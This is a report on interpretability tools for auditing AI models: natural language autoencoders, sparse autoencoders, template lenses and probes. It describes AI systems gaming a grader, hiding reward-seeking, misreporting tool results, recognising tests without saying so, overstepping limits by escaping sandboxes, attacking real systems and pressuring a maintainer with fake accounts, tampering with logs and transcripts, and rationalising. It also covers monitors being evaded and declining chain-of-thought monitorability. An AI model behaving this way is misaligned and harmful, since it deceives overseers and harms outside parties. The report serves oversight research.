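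In earlier tests at Anthropic, AI agents that acted as auditors could find the goal with an SAE whose training data included the documents about the fake paper, but not with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test with an SAE trained only on generic text. The agents' reports cited features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connects them. The SAE didn't reliably help the agents succeed, whether or not they could also see the model's training data.

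This is consistent with SAEs' weakness on concepts that are rare or absent in their training data. It also raises the possibility that the SAE in the earlier tests was mostly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. A real hidden goal might not come from any identifiable set of documents, and even if it did, an auditor wouldn't know to include them in the SAE's training data.

### Turning an activation into text

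Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper is mainly about a different way to read activations, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and tries to rebuild it, but the compressed version is ordinary text instead of a list of active features.

An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *activation verbalizer* receives a prompt in which an activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs. The *activation reconstructor* reads only this description and tries to produce the original activation. If $x$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $\hat{x}$ the reconstruction, training tries to minimize

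$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2, \qquad z \sim AV(x), \quad \hat{x} = AR(z)$$

This is the first term of the SAE's loss. No sparsity penalty is needed because the text is itself a bottleneck. A description has fewer than 500 tokens, and the activations come from longer passages, so the verbalizer can't copy everything the model has read.

At the start, the verbalizer has never been given an activation in place of a token, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

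The main training then uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and gets a score for each. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns to favour those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from how it wrote before. The finished NLAs accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

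### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The verbalizer is scored only on the reconstruction, so a true description and a false one get the same score if they lead the reconstructor to the same activation. Suppose a text is about the records of a Korean dynasty but doesn't mention King Jungjong. "Korean royal history" and "Korean royal history, with a mention of King Jungjong" may give nearly the same reconstruction, so adding the false detail would barely lower the verbalizer's score.

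A false claim in a description may even help the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did the most damage on average, but deleting false claims on a relevant subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. For example, a made-up king can still indicate the right dynasty. Results for individual claims varied a lot around these averages, so the reconstructor isn't much use for checking them one by one.

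NLAs often invent details. On the rabbit couplet, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. General claims about a text's theme were more accurate than specific ones, and claims that appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers could check these claims against the text, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, so the error rate for those is unknown.

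The two models could also develop a private code, in which the words carry information that the reconstructor can use but a human reader can't see. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became garbled even as the reconstructions improved. To look for subtler codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the descriptions' paragraphs, paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

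The verbalizer is also a full language model that can draw its own conclusions. If an activation indicates that a user mentioned vodka and snow, the verbalizer might write "Russian" even if the original model never made the connection. An SAE is much less able to add conclusions of its own, since it computes each feature's value from the activation with one simple calculation.

SAEs are limited to a fixed list of features, while an NLA can describe a combination of ideas that has no feature of its own, without anyone having to work out a label first. Researchers can compare the strengths in a feature record and trace them to directions in the activation, but they can't tell which part of an activation led an NLA's verbalizer to a particular phrase. NLAs might also miss things that a model can't put into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor, which simpler methods can sometimes detect.

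NLAs also take a lot of compute. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 500-token answer at a single layer takes about 250,000 tokens. In practice, researchers describe only selected parts of long transcripts.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before the model's release. Early versions sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one transcript, a distressed user mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

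The model seemed to keep treating Russian as the user's real first language. The researchers suspected that its training data included prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language, and they later found such data. This strongly supports the descriptions, because they led to a specific prediction about something outside the model.

In another case, the researchers rigged the model's code tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and was relying on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature from the question outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

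The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive. The NLA quickly provided a hypothesis, and the features provided a more rigorous check.

Researchers can also test a description by editing it. They run the reconstructor on the original and edited descriptions, then steer the model with the difference between the two results. For the rabbit couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description for the line break. With strong enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the verse with "rabbit" and usually chose "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were odd. So the description imperfectly captured something that affects the rhyme.

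The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, describes a more worrying case. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to its script. Its written reasoning didn't explain this, but the NLA descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader and referred to the variable as a way to mislead the grader.

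Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler version of this behaviour in Opus 4.6. They asked it for a random odd number, but told it in a system prompt that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often. This shows that the reward affected its choice, at least here. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

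### Knowing about a test without saying so

Safety tests are less informative when the model detects that it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Developers usually check for this by looking for remarks about tests in the model's reasoning, but this method misses any suspicion the model doesn't state.

In the blackmail scenario that Anthropic also used with Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 sometimes declined to blackmail anyone and wrote nothing about being tested. The NLA descriptions for one such transcript included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

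To see how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a model check whether any of their descriptions referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the results:

| Transcripts | Signs of test awareness in NLA descriptions |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
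| Real conversations on claude.ai | under 1% |

The model never expressed suspicion in the destructive coding test. On 10 of the 16 tests and benchmarks, the descriptions showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts. The model never mentioned this awareness on 7 of those 10.

Nobody can directly check what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the measure responds to things that should change the belief. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic also tended to lower it. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness was no higher on any of the 11 rewritten tests than on the original version, although several of the differences were too small to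 mean much.

The percentages don't measure how often the model thought it was being tested. With 50 descriptions per transcript, even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 descriptions would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method also misses real cases, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is unaware. On the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model's own writing showed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer. But even the tokens right next to a written remark about testing had descriptions that didn't mention testing.

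### NLAs and the hidden goal

The version of Haiku with a secret goal is a better test of NLAs because the right answer is known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had auditing agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate it. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the goal in 12% to 15% of attempts, while agents with other tools, including an SAE, did in less than 3%. A typical successful agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA descriptions of the model's answer, and found the habit described as a known bias of reward models.

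The NLA's descriptions sometimes named the fake Oxford paper, even though the documents about that paper weren't in the NLA's training text. It could do this because it started as a copy of the model, which had been trained on those documents. An SAE starts from random numbers, so it doesn't start with that knowledge.

NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, so an auditor who picked that layer would have missed the motive. When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once, and the NLA gave them no further advantage.

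Even in the best of these results without training data, the goal went undiscovered about six times out of seven. Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is more optimistic about current models. In Taylor's personal view, auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers have built into a model, if the model is aware of it, by reading activations or by simpler means such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. But Taylor also thinks that future models may be much harder to oversee.

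### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

The case for reading activations has grown stronger during 2026, mainly because chains of thought have become a less reliable guide. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called chains of thought a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for oversight, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* was still fairly reassuring. It found that models were bad at following instructions about what to put in their reasoning, which suggested that they would also have trouble hiding things from a monitor.

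Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that by September, researchers were saying OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked at how such changes come about. It measured how well models can solve problems without writing anything down, an ability that can let them plan something harmful without leaving any text to monitor. It also measured how well models can control what they write, which can let them keep a plan out of their text.

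OpenAI found that models that predict text better are also better at unwritten reasoning, and that some changes to a model's design improve it too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. Unwritten reasoning and control are only rough indicators of how easy a model is to monitor. But developers commonly make models more capable through better prediction and more reinforcement learning, and OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models advance.

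Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), an AISI report that draws on the institute's tests of new models before release, concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures. Without writing out any steps, Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes.

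Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models to do this, so the result doesn't show how often they do it unprompted.

Monitoring a model's actions without its reasoning can miss unwanted behavior. In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the total. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

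Some models also adjust to being watched. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A model is easy to catch when it writes such thoughts down, but one that can control its reasoning could learn to leave them out.

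The developers' findings are mostly consistent with AISI's. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a significant drop for Astra. OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, though their written reasoning about this was still transparent. METR, an independent organization that evaluates models, found no evidence that the agents had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

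Today's models have to write out a long line of reasoning in tokens, because they process each token through only a fixed number of layers. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns about designs with *opaque recurrence*, in which a model passes its internal numbers from one step to the next without turning them into words. Such a model could reason at length without writing anything, and its activations might be the only record of how it reached an answer.

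## What did reading activations add to a real incident investigation?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments in which researchers chose the prompts or built the hidden goal themselves. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain incidents it hadn't planned, and reading activations was one of the methods it tried. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository and used the resulting access to enter a security company's database.

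During that run, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and investigators wanted to know whether it believed this. If it did, it had made a factual mistake that better isolation and clearer instructions might have prevented. But if it suspected the environment was real and carried on anyway, it was willing to do real harm to finish a task.

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were part of the exercise. On August 31, it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still investigating whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that their surroundings were real, and that it would inspect their internal states. By September 9, Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude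 said.

### What the model's behaviour showed

Investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence of a real system. They took the outputs of the tools it had used, such as web pages and server replies, and showed each one, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of cases. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether it was real in 27%.

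The comparison is a little unfair because nobody asked Mythos 5 the question during the run, and the copies hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. That statement was a good reason to doubt the first few signs of a real internet, but it became a weaker one as the signs accumulated. Suppose a model starts 99% sure that everything is simulated, and each new output is twice as likely if the systems are real as if they are simulated. If the outputs are independent, ten of them make "real" about ten times as likely as "simulated". The actual run lasted 1,881 actions.

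Anthropic also cut the transcript off at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of its answers. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators wouldn't read (27%, against 13%).

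The most informative experiments changed the evidence and reran the model from that point. With signs of a real internet added just before it committed to its plan, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. When a tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model always gave up its original route, though in 22% of those runs it then looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

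This is good evidence that Mythos 5 interpreted its surroundings in a biased way, and that mild doubts did little to restrain it. This evidence doesn't settle whether the model had doubts during the original run that it never wrote down.

### The template lens

Investigators looked for such doubts with two tools that read activations. The NLA turns an activation into a text description. The *template lens*, or T-lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word.

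To build a template for "perhaps", researchers run the model on a large body of text, save the activation just before every "perhaps", and average them. They can then compare any new activation $x$ with this average, $m_{\text{perhaps}}$. Anthropic doesn't give its formula, but a common way to measure resemblance is cosine similarity:

$$\text{score} = \frac{x \cdot m_{\text{perhaps}}}{\|x\|\,\|m_{\text{perhaps}}\|}$$

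If activations had only two numbers and the template were (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.96 and an activation of (1, 0) would score 0.6. The higher score means the first activation is more like those that usually come before "perhaps", even if the model goes on to write something else.

The template lens is closely related to the simple probe that uses the difference between two averages. It needs no SAE and takes its examples from ordinary text, so researchers can build a template for any common word. But each score concerns a single word. Researchers can't tell from a high score for "perhaps" what the model is unsure about, or even that it is unsure, because some kinds of sentence tend to contain the word.

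### What the activations showed

The four main results are below. A "rationalization" signal means the NLA descriptions mentioned the model justifying an action it was already inclined to take.

| What investigators looked for | Found in | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words in the template lens, where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
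| "This is real" in NLA descriptions, where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| Rationalization in follow-up answers where Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
| Rationalization in follow-up answers where the internal research model carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal where it chose to stop |

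Only the template lens result has a percentage for comparison, and the difference is small. Uncertainty words were elevated at 11.6% of token positions where the model called its environment simulated, and at 8.2% in the control. The control rate is about 70% of the first rate, so an elevated score at any one position means very little.

The "this is real" signal is more striking. In one example, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page, but the NLA description referred to a real one. Investigators counted only cases where the surrounding text didn't contain the word "real" or question whether the environment was real, because the idea could otherwise have come from that text.

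The internal research model in the last row is unreleased and has roughly the abilities of Mythos 5. It got into an outside system after its assigned target shut down, and stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. When investigators asked whether it would take its next step if it were certain the target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases it continued anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

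This model's behaviour and activations gave a milder picture. While debating whether the internet was real, it labelled 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas separate copies that saw each piece alone labelled 66% that way. When questioned, it always admitted at least some bias. Using NLAs on the original transcript, Anthropic found a consistent rationalization signal at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise Anthropic found no sign of doubts the model hadn't written down. This slightly strengthens the result for Mythos 5, because it suggests that NLAs don't always produce "this is real" when a model on the real internet calls it a simulation. But Anthropic gives no rate for the research model to compare with the 19%.

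The activations mattered less for Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It wrote openly that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. Investigators could test that assumption by editing the text. Adding a notice that access wasn't permitted cut the share of runs in which it acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

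### What else the signals could mean

Anthropic points out that the rationalization signals could have a benign explanation. In those answers, Mythos 5 was writing an argument that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued with the task afterwards. An NLA description such as "building a justification for continuing" may therefore be an accurate summary of the text rather than evidence of a hidden motive.

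The comparison for the research model can't rule this out. When the model chose to stop, it had no reason to argue for continuing, so an NLA had no such argument to describe. The comparison may also have included too few answers to find a signal. Anthropic doesn't say how many it used, but if it used only the 15 in which the model said no and did stop, it had about an even chance of finding no signal even if rationalization was just as common in those answers.

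The "this is real" signal also has innocent explanations. The tool outputs did come from real systems, so the NLA's verbalizer might infer from details in the activation that a checkout page was real, even if Mythos 5 never drew that conclusion. The word "real" is also ambiguous. One description called a cryptocurrency wallet "real, funded, and completely unauthenticated", which could mean only that the wallet worked. And a model that keeps writing that something is simulated probably has to represent the possibility that it is real.

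Anthropic judged the white-box results inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. Its reasons were that NLAs can invent things and that the template lens gives only single-word scores. Anthropic treats agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept is present in the activations, but here they agreed only loosely. One found uncertainty and the other found claims that the environment was real. Anthropic doesn't report whether these signals appeared at the same points in the transcript.

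### Why written reasoning still counted for more

Anthropic writes that it trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It acknowledges that both methods, unlike reading activations and re-running edited transcripts, depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly. They may therefore seem an odd choice for judging whether the model meant what it wrote.

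However, investigators can learn a lot from a model's statements without assuming they are true. If Mythos 5 admits possible harm twice as often in a private note, at least some of its answers depend on who will read them, regardless of which answers are honest. When it did admit a chance of harm, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it took the admission back and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or scaled down in only 7%. So some of its answers can't have been honest reports of a settled belief.

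Comparisons like these are also less affected by imperfect measurement. The investigators used language models to classify much of the text, and they are most confident in results that compare the same classifier's output under different conditions. They advise more caution about a single rate from a single classifier, such as the 44 of 234 and the 103 of 2,430.

Relying on a model's written reasoning also has risks. One of Anthropic's monitors is a language model that reads transcripts after the fact and looks for sabotage and unusually reckless actions. When investigators gave it the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. When they removed the reasoning and left the actions and tool outputs, it flagged about 50%.

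Leaving out the reasoning doesn't always work, though. In the research model's transcript, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. When the monitor saw only the actions and outputs, it flagged nothing. A third source of evidence would be useful in both cases, if it were reliable enough.

### The UK test and METR's investigations

The UK AI Security Institute faced a similar question about a separate incident in July 2026, when it had deliberately given models internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. In August, the institute was still unsure how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test, according to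 Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four signs, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that continuing would be harmful and outside the task. Even with all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

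Järviniemi and colleagues also counted 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument in Mythos 5's answers about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file that any programmer with an AI coding assistant might have. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that it was probably engaging in motivated reasoning. They relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, and they concede that it's unclear how to verify either, since both come from the model under investigation.

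Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found unsanctioned actions in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that newer Claude models take such actions much less often, but not on why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models recognized the tests. Reliable readings of whether a model recognized a test without saying so would help settle this.

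Anthropic and the institute have both arranged for METR to review their incidents. METR has already reported on another incident from July, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The 91-page report doesn't contain the words "activation" or "interpretability", as Henry (2026) notes in the personal blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts but couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

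Investigators can recalculate activations after an incident from the model's weights and the exact text it processed, so nobody has to record them at the time. In the Hugging Face case, investigators didn't have access to the model, and some of the text was unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. Running a model on a falsified transcript would produce activations that didn't occur during the incident.

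### What better evidence would need

The most useful addition to Anthropic's results would be a baseline from cases where the right answer is known. Investigators could replay the same tool outputs to Mythos 5 after giving it strong reasons to think they are recordings, then count how often the NLA still outputs "this is real". If it did so for 15% of actions, the 234 actions would include about 35 false positives, and finding 44 would mean little. If it did so for 1%, they would include only two or three, and 44 would be hard to dismiss.

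Investigators could run a similar test of the benign reading of the rationalization signals by asking the model to copy out someone else's argument that an environment is simulated, with no task to continue. If the NLA's output still included "building a justification", that phrase would be describing the argument on the page.

Investigators should also fix their thresholds before looking at the results. Anthropic counted an answer as showing rationalization if at least 10 of its tokens carried the signal in at least 3 of 5 NLA samples. It doesn't say when it chose those numbers or how different ones would change the results. Repeated sampling filters out some random errors, but if each sample wrongly flagged 18% of answers, independently of the others, about 4% would still pass the test, which is the rate Anthropic found. Errors that recur across samples would pass even more easily.

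Even a well-calibrated signal would show only that the model had doubts, and a causal test is needed to find out whether they affected its behavior. Henry describes one that Anthropic ran on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model did not misbehave in any of 100 tempting scenarios, but in over 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. Some were derived from the difference between "fictional scenario" and "real scenario". When the researchers steered the model away from these directions, it mentioned tests less often, and with some directions it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of scenarios. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

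Investigators could try the same with Mythos 5 at the point where it committed to its plan, comparing the effect of steering it towards "real" with that of steering it equally strongly in random directions. The September assessment reports edits to the transcript but none to the activations. Those edits already suggest that Mythos 5 would often have gone ahead despite some doubt about the simulation, so the test might show that its belief in the simulation contributed less to the attack than its own explanations implied.

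## Do feature monitors detect problems better than simpler monitors?

Anthropic's investigators spent weeks on a handful of transcripts, but a monitor has to judge every message, usually within moments and with nobody checking. Its job is to flag harmful cases without flagging harmless ones, so it matters less whether a feature caused an answer or has exactly the right label. Tools much simpler than an SAE can do this job.

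### Four ways to build the same monitor

A company that wants to detect violent content in conversations with its chatbot can use a *text judge*, a language model that reads the conversation and answers a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" The judge needs no training examples, but it has to process the whole conversation again. To get a score instead of a yes-or-no answer, researchers can compare the judge's probabilities of replying "Yes" and "No".

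Another option is an ordinary probe on the chatbot's raw activations. The chatbot computes these anyway, so running a trained probe takes almost no extra compute. The builder has to choose which tokens' activations to use. Many studies use only the last token's, because attention may have gathered the relevant information there.

An *SAE probe* works in the same way but takes feature activations as its input. To reduce a conversation to a single list, builders often take each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, which is called *max-pooling*. If $f_i(t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$, the score is

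$$s = b + \sum_i w_i \max_t f_i(t)$$

where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$.

Prompting and probing can also be combined. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested *prompted probing*. They added the judge's question about violence to the end of the conversation, ran the model, and trained a probe on the activation at the last token instead of reading the model's answer. The question can lead the model to combine information about violence from the conversation in that activation.

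Putting the question last also saves computation. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens and the company has ten questions of 50 tokens each. The model can process the conversation once and then each question, for a total of 1,500 tokens. If each question came first, the model would have to process the conversation again every time, for a total of 10,500 tokens.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

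A probe trained on thousands of labelled conversations has an advantage over a judge given none, but that advantage comes from the training data, not from the use of activations. A comparison is also unfair if one method has access to every token and the other only to the last, or if researchers try hundreds of settings for the method they favor and only a few for the other. Computation matters too, since a slightly worse monitor that uses a hundredth of the compute may be the better choice.

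The test data are probably the hardest part to get right. A monitor trained on known *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, may learn their incidental wording and fail on new ones. Good studies therefore also test monitors *out of distribution*, on data that differ in kind from the training data.

Many of the studies below report a score called AUROC. This is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect monitor gets 1. It doesn't depend on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, which also means that it doesn't tell the operator how many false alarms to expect. Others report F1, which combines *precision* $P$, the share of flagged cases that are real, with *recall* $R$, the share of real cases that get flagged:

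$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A monitor with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% has an F1 of about 64%.

### Features against ordinary probes

One of the best-known tests is *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published in March 2025. The team tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts that contained jailbreaks, and kept some new jailbreaks for the out-of-distribution test. They had good reason to expect feature probes to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features has less room to fit minor accidents of the training data than a probe on raw activations, which can put weight on thousands of numbers.

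The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, so the task left the SAE probes little room to do better. But the SAE probes did worse, even though handling unfamiliar prompts was supposed to be their strength. Smith and colleagues concluded that ordinary probes work very well and take little compute, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for difficult conditions in which features should have an advantage, but SAE probes didn't consistently beat the alternatives. The researchers also tried using SAEs to find poor-quality datasets, build probes that draw on many tokens, and spot *spurious correlations*, which are cues that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data. All three uses looked promising until they found simple methods without SAEs that did about as well.

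*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the researchers repeatedly got encouraging results for SAEs, then saw the improvement disappear when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. They had hoped SAEs would do better, which makes the negative result more credible. They don't rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

However, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues), presented at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, found that a classifier using SAE features beat both a classifier based on word counts and a probe on the raw activation of the last token. The researchers used ready-made SAEs for three Gemma 2 models to detect jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages. They added up each feature's activations over the whole text and recorded only whether the total was above 1.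 A simple classifier trained on these yes-or-no values reached an F1 above 0.8, averaged over the classes.

Features from the middle layers usually worked best. A classifier trained on English text also detected toxic text in other languages, though moderately worse than classifiers trained on those languages.

This shows that features can support a decent classifier, but it isn't strong evidence that they beat raw activations, because the SAE classifier had information from every token while the raw probe had only the last one. A fairer comparison would use an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens to draw on. Gallifant and colleagues also left out models fine-tuned for the task, because they were comparing methods that people can interpret.

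Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI compared more kinds of monitor on one model, a version of GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 features on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion tokens of chat. They tested how well the monitors detected harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts, wrong answers to short factual questions, and positive or negative sentiment in film reviews.

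Prompted probing was generally the best method when there were few labelled examples. With many examples, SAE probes did about as well, and they generally beat ordinary last-token probes. The SAE probes needed max-pooling to do this, but it made probes on raw activations worse, as expected, since a high value for one number in a raw activation has no particular meaning. Sentiment was an exception, apparently because the last token held most of the useful information and pooling mainly added noise.

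All the probes detected wrong factual answers much better than the text judge did. Therefore, when GPT-4o was asked directly whether an answer was correct, it didn't use all the relevant information in its activations. But Tillman and Mossing put little effort into the judge's prompt and didn't let the judge reason before answering, so a better judge would probably have narrowed the gap.

Features did less well on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained monitors on one kind of conversation and tested them on another, such as training on English and testing on other languages. SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes in two of the four comparisons, while prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary probes in all four. Adding SAE features or the judge's answer to prompted probing barely helped, so the methods seem to pick up much of the same information.

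There is one safety argument against the winning method, which asks the model a monitoring question. A model trying to protect its own harmful output could treat the question as a cue to lie or hide what it knows. A probe that runs on activations the model has already computed gives it no such cue. Tillman and Mossing saw no sign of this problem, but they did not test models trained to deceive. They also mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods, although it had a different and larger training set.

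### Rakuten's personal-data detector

Feature monitors have had at least one commercial success. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the SAE probe that the two companies built for this. Goodfire supplied the system, so its figures are not independent.

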